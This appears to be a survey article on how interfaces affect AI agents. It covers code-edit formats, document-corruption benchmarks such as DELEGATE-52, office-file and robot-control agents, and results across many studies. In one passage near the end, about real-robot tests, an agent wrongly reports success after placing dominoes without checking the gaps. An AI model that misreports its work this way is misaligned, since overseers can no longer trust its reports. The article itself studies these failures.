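The paper attributes the agents' failures mainly to poor grounding and to not using the editor's features. In a small sample of runs checked by hand, 95% of GPT-4o's runs, 35% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 20% of Claude Sonnet 4's contained at least one wrong click or misreading of the screen. (One passage in the paper swaps the figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which wouldn't fit their scores.) If only a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4's runs contained such an error, grounding can't explain most of its failures. The newer model also paid more attention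 to the results of its actions, ignoring the unchanged screenshot in only one of five further tests with a blocked action.

All these results are old. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and screen agents have improved a lot on OSWorld since then, so the gap on programming tasks is probably smaller today.

### One small change, written six ways

An agent that uses commands avoids the mouse, but it still has to tell a program where its new code belongs. Suppose the factory dashboard's code includes these lines, numbered here for reference:

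```
1  def too_hot(reading):
2      limit = 80
3      return reading > limit
4
5  def too_loud(reading):
6      limit = 80
7      return reading > limit
```

The temperature limit should rise to 90, and the noise limit should stay at 80.

The simplest method is to rewrite the whole file. The model outputs all seven lines again, with 90 in line 2, and the harness overwrites the old version. The change can't land in the wrong place. But to change one line in a file of 2,000, the model has to retype the other 1,999, which is slow and expensive and gives it many chances to alter something by accident.

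With search-and-replace, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new:

```
SEARCH
def too_hot(reading):
    limit = 80
REPLACE
def too_hot(reading):
    limit = 90
```

The model has to include the function's first line here because "limit = 80" occurs twice in the file. The instructions in *ChainSWE* (2026), a test of agents that fix several bugs, require the quoted text to match the file exactly, including the spaces, and to occur only once. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a program derived the edits from the correct answers, so no model could misquote the file, but 11 of 97 edits still failed, all because the search text matched more than one place.

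A *diff* is the format that programmers use to record changes:

```
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 def too_hot(reading):
-    limit = 80
+    limit = 90
     return reading > limit
```

The numbers at the top mean that the change covers three lines starting at line 1, both before and after the edit. A minus marks a line to remove, and a plus marks one to add. All 97 diffs in *Copy-as-Decode* worked, though their headers took extra tokens. But a program had calculated the line numbers, which models often get wrong.

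Alternatively, the model can give only a range of lines and the new text, such as "edit 2:2" followed by "limit = 90". This is very short, but it can damage the file if the file has changed since the model read it. If a colleague adds a line at the top, line 2 becomes "def too_hot(reading):", and the edit overwrites the start of the function. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that when the text moved by one line, no line-range edit worked correctly, and 99.1% of the files were damaged without any error message.

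Line anchors add a check that protects against this. Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains a coding harness, designed a version called hashline, in which every line appears with its number and a short tag calculated from its contents, such as "2:f1". To replace that line, the model refers to it as 2:f1. If the line has since changed, the tag will almost certainly not match, and the harness will reject the edit. GitHub's format for quick edits in its Copilot assistant works similarly, except that the model repeats the old line instead of a tag. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a patch is invalid if the first line it deletes doesn't match the numbered line in the file.

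Finally, the model can refer to code by name, for example by asking the harness to replace the function `too_hot`. It then doesn't need to give line numbers or quote the old code. But large files often contain several functions with the same name. In *Look Before You Leap*, edits by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, even when nothing in the file had moved.

### How much the edit command matters

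The idea of testing the interface separately from the model goes back to SWE-agent. Its edit command replaced a range of lines and then showed the updated file, which made the model less likely to use outdated line numbers. The command also ran a linter, a program that detects errors in code, and discarded edits that introduced certain errors. When Yang and colleagues removed the command and had GPT-4 Turbo edit files through the ordinary shell, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18.0% (54 tasks solved) to 10.3% (31 tasks).

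An extra tool could also lower the agent's score. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, the agent scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. It tended to go through every match and use up its budget. Showing the agent whole files instead of 100 lines at a time cut its score to 12.7%. Yang and colleagues had adjusted the interface to GPT-4 Turbo on separate practice tasks, so these results don't show which tools would suit other models.

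In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Can Bölük (2026) tested 16 models, changing only the edit tool. He introduced small bugs into files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and asked each model to fix them. The test had 180 tasks, each run three times. The models made their edits using OpenAI's patch format (a kind of diff), search-and-replace or Bölük's own line tags.

Patches were the worst choice for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1 repaired 6.7% of the bugs with patches and 68.3% with the best alternative. Grok 4, a much stronger model, produced patches that failed to apply 50.7% of the time. Bölük suspects that OpenAI prepares its own models for this format, which would have put the others at a disadvantage. The difference between line tags and search-and-replace was much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 78.3% of the bugs with line tags, five points more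 than with search-and-replace.

A smaller test didn't reproduce even that advantage. The programmer nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, tried three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. Averaged over the languages, the results were:

| Model | Search-and-replace | Line tags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.7% | 58.3% |

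Line tags did worst in Python, where indentation matters. nwyin also points out that Bölük's harness reported code errors to the model so it could try again, which may have interacted with the edit format. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, the differences in the table may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think line tags are better in general.

Of 20 failed search-and-replace edits, only one failed because of a stray space. In about 11, the model had quoted code that didn't exist, and in about eight it had copied line numbers into the search text. Ignoring differences in spacing therefore wouldn't have helped much. Approximate matching can also put edits in the wrong place without warning. In *Look Before You Leap*, this happened with 2.3% of single edits, and 39% when a request contained several.

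### Training a model on each format

A model may do badly with a format simply because it has seen little of it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, reduced this problem by training copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on the same edits in different formats. They then averaged each copy's success rate over five tests:

| Format | Average success |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
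| Diff placed by line number, without surrounding lines | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers visible in the source code | 31.1% |
| Diff placed by line number, with three surrounding lines | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers visible in the source code | 37.7% |
| Diff placed by matching the surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Rewriting whole functions or similar blocks | 57.3% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 48.7% by rewriting whole files, and it scored lower after learning to write numbered diffs. Part of that drop comes from the test, because the program that applied the diffs relied only on the line numbers. A program that also checked the surrounding lines could have corrected a number that was off by one.

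Placing a diff by its text recovered most of the loss. Cheng and colleagues suggest the remaining gap exists because diffs break code into fragments, while models learn mostly from complete programs. Rewriting a complete function fits that training better, and it matched the whole-file score. On long files, a version that chose between rewriting functions and rewriting the whole file cut time and cost by over 30%. Scores differed less between formats in a model twice the size, which scored 63.9% with whole files and 62.2% with diffs placed by text.

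### Current models

If stronger models cope better with awkward formats, better edit commands should help weaker models most. In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They kept the prompts and budgets the same but replaced the usual commands for reading and editing text with commands that refer to functions and classes by name. The new edit command also rejects any change that would leave the file with invalid syntax.

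| Model | Text commands | Commands by name | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +40.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38.1% |

GPT-5 nano's score doubled with the new commands. It finished 36 of the 500 tasks without submitting any change, down from 233 with text commands. Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, gained nothing, presumably because it could seldom work out how to fix the bug. A better edit command helps most when a model can work out the right code but can't get it into the file.

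*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an extreme case, using long files in the statistical language R. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, almost never wrote a valid edit. When they only had to return the corrected functions and a program inserted them into the file, they succeeded in nearly every run with feedback tied to specific lines of code.

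GPT-5's gain of 1.2 points is six bugs out of 500 and may be chance, but its costs fell by about a fifth. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini without the edit command. Its score fell by only 1.4 points, but the cost rose by 38.7% because the agent needed more attempts and more checking. Without the new reading command, the score fell by 5.2 points, so finding the right code mattered more for the score than how the agent changed it.

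Edit formats therefore still matter, but for strong models they now mostly affect cost. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5 and probably fail even fewer tasks because of a familiar edit command. An unfamiliar format can still cause a strong model to fail often. Grok 4 was a leading model of its generation, yet half its patches failed to apply. Small models are still affected most, and a low coding score for one of them may reflect trouble with the edit command more than its ability to program.

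## Documents: rewriting a file and editing it with tools

Many programs come with tests that catch a bad edit, but a contract or a set of accounts usually doesn't. If a model changes one clause and also alters a figure three pages later, the file opens normally and the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

Tools should help a model make small edits, because a command that replaces one line leaves the rest of the document unchanged. Without such a command, the model has to retype the whole document. If it copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time, it will make at least one copying mistake in a 4,000-token document about a third of the time.

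*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested whether tools protect documents, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark released by Microsoft in April 2026. The four models tested both with and without tools damaged documents more when they used tools.

### A ledger taken apart and put back together

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python code, all in plain text. Laban and colleagues collected 310 sets of real documents, each with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens of material to edit. They also wrote edits that a second instruction can reverse.

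One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges those files into one ledger in date order. This pair of edits is a *round trip*. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can grade the work by comparing the two versions, without writing a reference answer.

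Suppose the ledger includes a $212 payment for pizza. If the model leaves the payment out of every category file, or copies it as $221, the merged ledger will contain the error. But if the model puts the payment in the travel file, merging by date may return it to its original place and hide the mistake. A round trip therefore measures how much content survives, but it can miss a bad edit, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge.

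A model could also get full marks by doing nothing. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps. The model being tested had attempted all or part of the edit in 93.8% of them, and only part of it in about one step in six. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

For each kind of document, a program extracts and compares the contents, ignoring harmless differences in wording or layout. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower a model's score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

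The full test runs ten round trips, or 20 interactions, in a row, each starting from the output of the previous one. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need. For the ledger, these include the organisation's reimbursement policy.

### Scores with and without tools

In the main experiment, 19 models worked without tools and wrote out the changed files. Four of them also did the test as agents that could read, write and delete files and run Python scripts. The table shows how much of the original survived, as an average score out of 100.

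| Model | No tools, 2 interactions | No tools, 20 interactions | Tools, 2 interactions | Tools, 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 83.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 84.4 | 40.4 |

By the end, the four models scored an average of 6 points lower with tools than without. GPT-5.4 scored only 3 points lower, and that whole gap appeared in the first round trip. After that, its score fell by about 21 points with tools and 23 without.

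Without tools, the 19 models lost about half of the content on average, but 17 of them preserved Python almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, preserved 98% or more of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains. Losses were also greater in longer documents. In a separate test without the irrelevant documents, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content after 20 interactions when documents were about 1,000 tokens long, but 59.9% when they were about 10,000.

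The losses don't build up as evenly as the averages suggest. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. If it had lost the same proportion in each of the ten, it would have finished with

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56,

or about 56%, but it finished with 71.5%. After the first round trip, its average loss was only about 3% each time. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 round trips, GPT-5.4 still had 58.7% left, whereas a constant loss would have left about 5%.

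The likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others. In 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs, the score dropped by at least 10 points in the first round trip. If every run had faced that risk in every round trip, about 78% would have had such a drop by the end, but only 55.2% did. The difficult documents seem to have these drops early, while the easy ones keep avoiding them. Most document sets also had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones.

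Across the models, these large drops account for about 80% of the total damage, so finding the first few edits clean doesn't mean the next one will be. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot. In a ledger, for example, a changed amount is harder to notice than a missing month.

Laban and colleagues also ran nine image models on six photographs, and the best scored only about 30% for visual similarity after 20 interactions. This score isn't comparable with the scores for text. Some of the edits could also hardly be reversed. For example, repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh removes much of the original detail, and no later instruction can bring it back.

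### Why the tools didn't help

Laban and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that tools make the model process more text, and models tend to do worse with long inputs. GPT-5.4 processed 2.1 times as many input tokens with tools as without, and GPT-4.1 processed 4.6 times as many.

But those totals add up everything the agent received over a whole task, during which it made about eight to ten tool calls. At any moment, the agent was probably working with less text than the model without tools, which received all the documents at once. The agent started with only a list of file names and opened between 7% and 22% of the irrelevant files, depending on the model. Long inputs therefore seem a weak explanation.

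Being able to ignore the irrelevant documents should have helped the agents. When Laban and colleagues removed those documents from the test without tools, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. On average, the agents finished about 6 points behind the models that received the irrelevant documents, which is the published gap, and about 12 points behind the models that never received them. The agents did open some of those documents, so the fairest figure is probably between 6 and 12.

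Another explanation is that the tasks don't suit short scripts. The researchers left out jobs like sorting a spreadsheet, which a few lines of code can do perfectly, and chose edits that also require understanding the text. A script can't easily classify "Domino's, $212" as food for an event or a reimbursement to a volunteer. But once the model had decided, a script could still move the payment without retyping it, so this explanation accounts better for why the agents needed to read the ledger than for why they damaged it.

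The most convincing explanation is that the agents often used their tools to read a file, type out a new version and save it, much as they would have done without tools. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone in only 10% of its tasks and GPT-5.1 in 15%, and they scored 9 and 8 points lower with tools. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did so in 39% and 45% of tasks and lost only about 3 points each. Four models are too few to prove the connection, but this pattern is what you'd expect if retyping caused most of the damage.

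Laban similarly told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and that they resort to rewriting the whole file when they fail. He suggests giving them specialised tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The model would choose which entries to move, and the function would copy them exactly.

### Was the harness too simple?

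The main objection to the experiment is that few people would give an agent such basic tools. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison said that reading and writing whole files is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Another Hacker News commenter argued that coding agents, like people, search for the right passage and change only that, so the experiment didn't test how anyone uses them.

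The objection is partly right. The harness had no search-and-replace command, and the design of an edit command can matter a great deal, as SWE-agent showed for code. But the agents could run Python, which can do a search-and-replace in a line or two. A better edit command also wouldn't help much with many of these tasks, because Laban and colleagues deliberately chose edits that transform the document. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, moves every entry in it. They found that splitting, merging and classifying caused more damage than local changes to the text. DELEGATE-52 is therefore a poor test of the original expectation, which was about changing one line and leaving the others alone.

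Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later conceded much of the point about the harness. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says the simplified harness doesn't represent production systems, which can limit the damage with checking steps and specialised tools, but it gives no measurements of how much those would help. The 19% to 34% loss it reports for strong models matches that of the five best models working without tools, so a better harness alone doesn't address that loss.

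Nobody appears to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with a stronger harness or with newer models. The lack of results for newer models may matter more, because GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and Laban told VentureBeat that models could soon reach the top of the scale if this continued. The best current models probably do much less damage than the table shows. Whether tools now help them is harder to guess, but the stronger models in the test already used more code, and tools lowered their scores less.

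### Small changes to long documents

For small changes, the evidence fits the original expectation better. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that edits scientific manuscripts written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, by replacing a short range of lines. The system keeps a change only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. In a stress test with planted faults, these patches scored 1.00 on a measure of how much earlier work survived, while rewriting the whole section scored 0.00.

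The perfect score against zero came from a test that used patches from an answer key, not from a model. The result shows that a small patch protects the surrounding text when the patch is right, but not how often a model would write the right patch. *PatchWrite* also gave readers 16 pairs of finished documents, and they preferred the patched version every time when the facts had to stay the same. Both versions had repaired the original fault, so the difference was in what else had changed.

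Some unwanted changes come from a model's habits and have little to do with its tools. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much models alter code beyond what a fix requires. A more explicit prompt cut the excess roughly in half for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their reasoning settings, and both models fixed slightly more of the problems. If the same is true of documents, a more explicit prompt could prevent some of the unwanted changes.

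However, a narrow edit can leave the rest of a document inconsistent with the change. If someone changes the caption of Figure 3 in a long report, every paragraph that discusses the figure may need to change too, and an agent that reads only the caption will not update them. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of document editing, includes 200 edits of this kind, in which the system has to find all the affected sections. Patching a picture piece by piece has the same weakness, as does changing the dashboard's threshold without its alert count. Rewriting the whole document at least puts every affected paragraph in front of the model.

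### Slides, spreadsheets and Word files

DELEGATE-52 uses plain text, but most office work happens in formatted files. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed folder of smaller files that hold the text, styles, comments, charts and animations. A model would rarely type all of that out itself. It usually writes a script that creates or changes the file, or opens the file in the office program and works on screen.

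A script written in one go is the closest equivalent here to producing a document directly, and it often fails. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models 200 tasks from a standardised office skills exam and had them write a program for each without running it first. Most of the programs crashed before producing anything. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 34.7% on an English translation of the exam.

Office programs are also designed for people who can see the options. A person picks a table style from a gallery of pictures, but a script has to give the style's exact name or number. An agent that can run its script and read the error message can try again, so the low scores are due to allowing only one attempt as well as to using code.

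*PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 on-screen tasks in the web version of PowerPoint, using 12 real slide decks. Each agent had at most 30 steps. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 45% of the tasks, while people completed 80%.

The grading gives partial credit and also penalises damage. Each task has core requirements and secondary ones, and the secondary ones include leaving other slides alone. In the simplest case,

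score = core − 0.3 × (1 − secondary),

where both parts run from 0 to 1 and the score can't fall below zero. An agent that does everything the user asked but meets only half of the secondary requirements gets 0.85. Even if it fails all of them it still gets 0.7, which seems generous to an agent that has wrecked the rest of the deck. But only a perfect 1 counts as a completed task, so the 45% is much stricter than Claude's average score of 0.57.

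One task was to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. The agent drew a circle for it in the wrong place and didn't update a second diagram that showed how the processors share time. It could have made the second mistake just as easily in a script.

The grading would also work for scripts, because it compares only the file before and after the task. Gandhi and colleagues focused on screen agents because common tools for scripting PowerPoint support only some of its features. The Python library python-pptx, for example, doesn't support animations or transitions, so the graders had to read those from the underlying files.

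In the 440-task study, GPT-5.4 did far better on presentation tasks when it worked on screen than when it used commands. But the agents using commands weren't allowed to edit the files with scripts, so the study doesn't show how working on screen compares with scripting.

An agent that edits a spreadsheet through the screen has to drag across exactly the right cells, and being off by one row can make a total wrong. In *From Task to Tutorial* (2025), an agent called ExeAgent used API calls to operate Excel, and it completed more tasks in fewer steps than agents that worked only on screen. The screen agents often chose the wrong control or did something other than what they had planned. The agents also differed in other ways, so the API calls may not be the only reason ExeAgent did better.

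*From Imperative to Declarative* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by adding to a screen agent instead of replacing it. The agent could state the result a control should produce and leave the steps, such as navigating menus, to a program. If that failed, it could still click. On 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, this raised the success rate to 1.67 times that of the screen-only version, averaged over several models, and cut the number of steps by 43.5%. Of the remaining failures, 81% came from poor planning and 19% from trouble finding or operating controls.

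These results come from older models, and stronger ones may need less help. Aggarwal and Welleck expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well through a screen or an API, differing only in efficiency. But even a much better model would be limited to the functions python-pptx provides, unless it edited the underlying files directly, with a greater risk of damaging them.

Tests that check whether an edit leaves the rest of the file intact are still fairly new. *WordInferBench* (2026) lets six coding agents edit Word files however they choose, then scores whether they made the requested change separately from whether they preserved everything else. A combined score could hide the fact that an agent made the right change but lost the footnotes. *DocOps* (2026), which tests agents on files in their original formats, found that agents performed substantially worse when tasks had more dependent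 steps or required them to preserve more of a document's structure.

Long jobs are hard for people as well. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, collected 100 office tasks that take a person 2.32 hours on average. The checks apply only to the finished files, so agents may use scripts, the screen or both. Agents lose points for damage that the user would have to repair. The models tested included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best model scored 17.91 and the human workers scored 27.79, so the grading must be very strict, and a low score doesn't mean that a model is far behind an ordinary office worker. The typical market price of the work was about $5 a task, and the models were much cheaper and faster than the people.

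## Whether the gap lies in the model or the interface

An agent that scripts its slides with python-pptx can't animate them, a failure that a better library would fix. An agent working in PowerPoint itself may click the wrong item in the animation menu, and a better model would probably fix that.

A gap between pathways can have at least three explanations. The model may lack a skill that one pathway needs. The interface may lack an operation or hide information. Or the model may have the skill but not use it unless something prompts it to. Each explanation predicts what should happen when a tester changes one thing and repeats the task:

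| Explanation | Example from the factory dashboard | What should help | What shouldn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | The agent clicks the cell next to the threshold | Training, a stronger model, or the cell's exact coordinates | A reminder to be careful |
| Interface limit | No command changes the threshold | Adding the command | A stronger model with the same commands |
| Unused skill | The agent could read the alert count but never checks it | A hint, another attempt or more reasoning | More commands |

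### Clicking, tracking and long chains of steps

A model working on screen needs grounding, the ability to locate the right element, and it can misclick by aiming badly or by choosing the wrong target. *ConClick* (2026), an analysis of ten models on five datasets, found that most wrong clicks landed on another element and that different models repeatedly chose the same wrong ones. Telling similar controls apart therefore seems harder than clicking them accurately. If every model mistakes one icon for another, the icons may be too alike, but models trained on similar data could also share a weakness. Most grounding tests involve only single clicks, as *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) points out, so they show little about dragging or drawing.

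An agent also has to keep track of the state of its work. In one task from the OSWorld 2.0 study by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a chat message overrides one of the rules while an agent is processing purchase orders. Agents often kept following the old rule, or lost details they had read hundreds of steps earlier. Agents need this skill in every pathway, but a screen makes it harder because it shows only part of the state. As Yang and colleagues explain, a spreadsheet can display the same total whether the cell holds a formula or a typed number, so even a model that read the screenshot perfectly couldn't tell which it was without clicking the cell, which adds a step.

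Extra steps are costly. If each step succeeds with probability p, and all n steps have to succeed, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ.

At 95% reliability per step, an agent finishes a 5-step task 77% of the time and a 50-step task 8% of the time. A 5-step pathway could therefore beat a 50-step one by about 70 percentage points even if the model were equally reliable at each step in both. At 99% reliability per step, the agent finishes the 50-step task 61% of the time.

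The calculation leaves out recovery from errors. If the agent with 95% reliability notices and successfully repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. Agents seem to spend little effort on recovery. In the OSWorld 2.0 study, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity.

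The models must recover from some errors, though, or take many steps that don't matter. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time, and it fully completed 13.9% of the tasks. If every step mattered and it never recovered from an error, that completion rate would require 99.4% reliability at each step.

Agents did do worse on long tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But agents also had trouble with short tasks. Of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents by the study's measure of partial credit.

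### Misreading the screen

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 kinds of visual puzzle, such as moving the vehicles that block a red car, which they had to solve by clicking and dragging. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. Three of the paper's authors, who hadn't helped to build the puzzles, solved 94.1%.

Ding and colleagues then looked for the main cause of each of 380 failures by these three models. Misreading the picture accounted for 57.1%, and clicking at the wrong coordinates accounted for none. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) defines a grounding error as one where the agent picks the right target and the right kind of action but misses. By that definition, the strongest models seem to have largely overcome grounding errors, at least on these puzzles. Even in the puzzles that showed the result of every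 move, which let the models check their work, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures. The puzzles are designed to be visually demanding, however, so misreading is probably less common in a spreadsheet.

Models also misread pictures when they have no software to operate. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, consists of 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front aren't steaming. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at simple things. But the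 questions need no tools, so a poor harness can't explain the errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in professional web applications for work such as video editing, 3D modelling and circuit design. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without special expertise completed over 80%. Since people could do most of the tasks, the applications evidently had the functions needed, which counts against the interface being the limit. The result dates from June 2026, so newer agents may do better.

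Even when a person and an agent use the same program, their interfaces differ somewhat. The person watches the screen continuously, while the agent usually gets a still image after each action. One OSWorld 2.0 task includes a pop-up window that keeps moving. The agent can find the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A faster harness might fix this without any change to the model.

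### Changing only the interface

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the interface in 30 simulated robot tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance or inserting a graphics card. The commands for moving the robot changed, while the cameras, robots and scoring stayed the same.

Of the six kinds of command, some moved the robot's hand by a fixed amount, some gave the hand a position to move to, and some carried out a whole skill, such as picking up an object. With each kind, the agent either issued one action per reply or wrote a short Python program that could combine several, which made 12 interfaces. A thirteenth let the agent choose freely. Each agent attempted 150 runs with each interface. The table gives some of the success rates.

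| Interface | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) | Codex (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed-size movement per reply | 45.3% | 72.0% |
| One hand position per reply | 75.3% | 74.7% |
| One whole skill per reply | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Programs that move the hand by chosen amounts | 80.7% | 70.0% |
| Programs that set hand positions | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Free choice | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| Average of all 13 interfaces | 70.1% | 72.2% |

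Claude Code's success rate ranged from 45.3% with its worst interface to 80.7% with its best, while its average across interfaces differed from Codex's by only 2.1 points. Bai and colleagues conclude that the interface mattered far more than the choice of agent, but they are comparing one agent's best and worst scores with a difference between averages. With the interface that allowed one fixed-size movement per reply, the agents were 27 points apart. The interface mattered a great deal to Claude Code but less to Codex, whose scores varied by only 17 points across all 13 interfaces.

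Programs helped Claude Code partly by reducing the number of decisions it had to make. Its average success rate rose from 64.0% with one action per reply to 75.0% with programs, and its median number of replies fell from 30 to 12. The simulator increased this advantage because each reply took eight simulated seconds, during which objects kept moving.

In a smaller test, Bai and colleagues separated the benefit of combining actions from the benefit of checking between them. Claude Code succeeded in 57.8% of runs with one action per reply, 65.6% when it could send a list of actions but see the results only at the end, and 75.6% with programs that could check the results and adjust along the way. Each figure comes from 90 runs, so the gain from sending a list could be due to chance, but the total gain of 18 points probably isn't.

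Claude Code's programs beat single actions on five tasks in simulation, 90.0% to 66.7%, but lost on a real robot, 36.0% to 42.0%. Objects slipped, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm. One program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and Claude Code then wrongly reported success. Ordinary software is more like the simulator, because a command usually does the same thing every time.

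In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) varied the interface of ordinary software by installing old releases. They gave agents 255 tasks in six applications and tested four releases of each application. The agents wrote code that called each application's own functions. The tasks and verifiers stayed the same across releases, and they kept only tasks that were possible in every release. A task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

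Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. The largest gains came in the mapping program QGIS, where Haiku went from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%. In one task, the agent had to colour a map by each country's GDP, in bands of equal width. With the old release, it had to build eleven bands through a long series of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. With the new release, a single operation creates all the bands from their width, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

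Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to operations that are easier to find and understand, and that match what users want to do. The models may also have seen more code for the newer releases in training, which would raise their scores even if the new interface were no better designed.

In every release, agents could often change a setting but not easily read it back. To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues generated their own sets of commands and told DeepSeek not to use the ones that read a file's contents. Its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% overall, and from 63.2% to 32.9% on spreadsheets. The model and the editing commands hadn't changed, so the missing information caused the drop. In one task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. It couldn't read which way the chair was facing, so it turned the chair 180 degrees and left it sideways to the table.

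However, a good interface didn't make up for a weaker model. On a larger set of 368 tasks, Haiku passed 61.4% with the applications' own functions and 67.4% with the best generated commands, a gain of 6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.4% with the applications' own functions, 16 points more than Haiku. The CLI-Anything commands, which the 440-task study also used, were far worse, and DeepSeek passed only 17.4% with them. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of those failures to missing commands, and Zhou and colleagues gave a similar explanation for most of the failures in their own study. The interface can therefore matter a great deal when it lacks basic operations, but only modestly once it covers most of the work.

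In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model improve an agent's interface automatically. The model reads records of the agent's attempts at practice tasks, writes new functions and passes them to the agent for its next attempts. The system tends to develop further the sets of functions that score best on 15 separate tasks. With the resulting functions, Qwen3.8-27B fully completed 21.30% of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 5.56% when it used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The intermediate results show where the gain came from:

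| How Qwen3.8-27B worked | Tasks completed (of 108) | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 6 | 5.56% | 20.69% |
| Code, with no prepared functions | 17 | 15.74% | 44.93% |
| Code, with a starter set of functions | 21 | 19.44% | 44.90% |
| Code, with the evolved functions | 23 | 21.30% | 46.90% |

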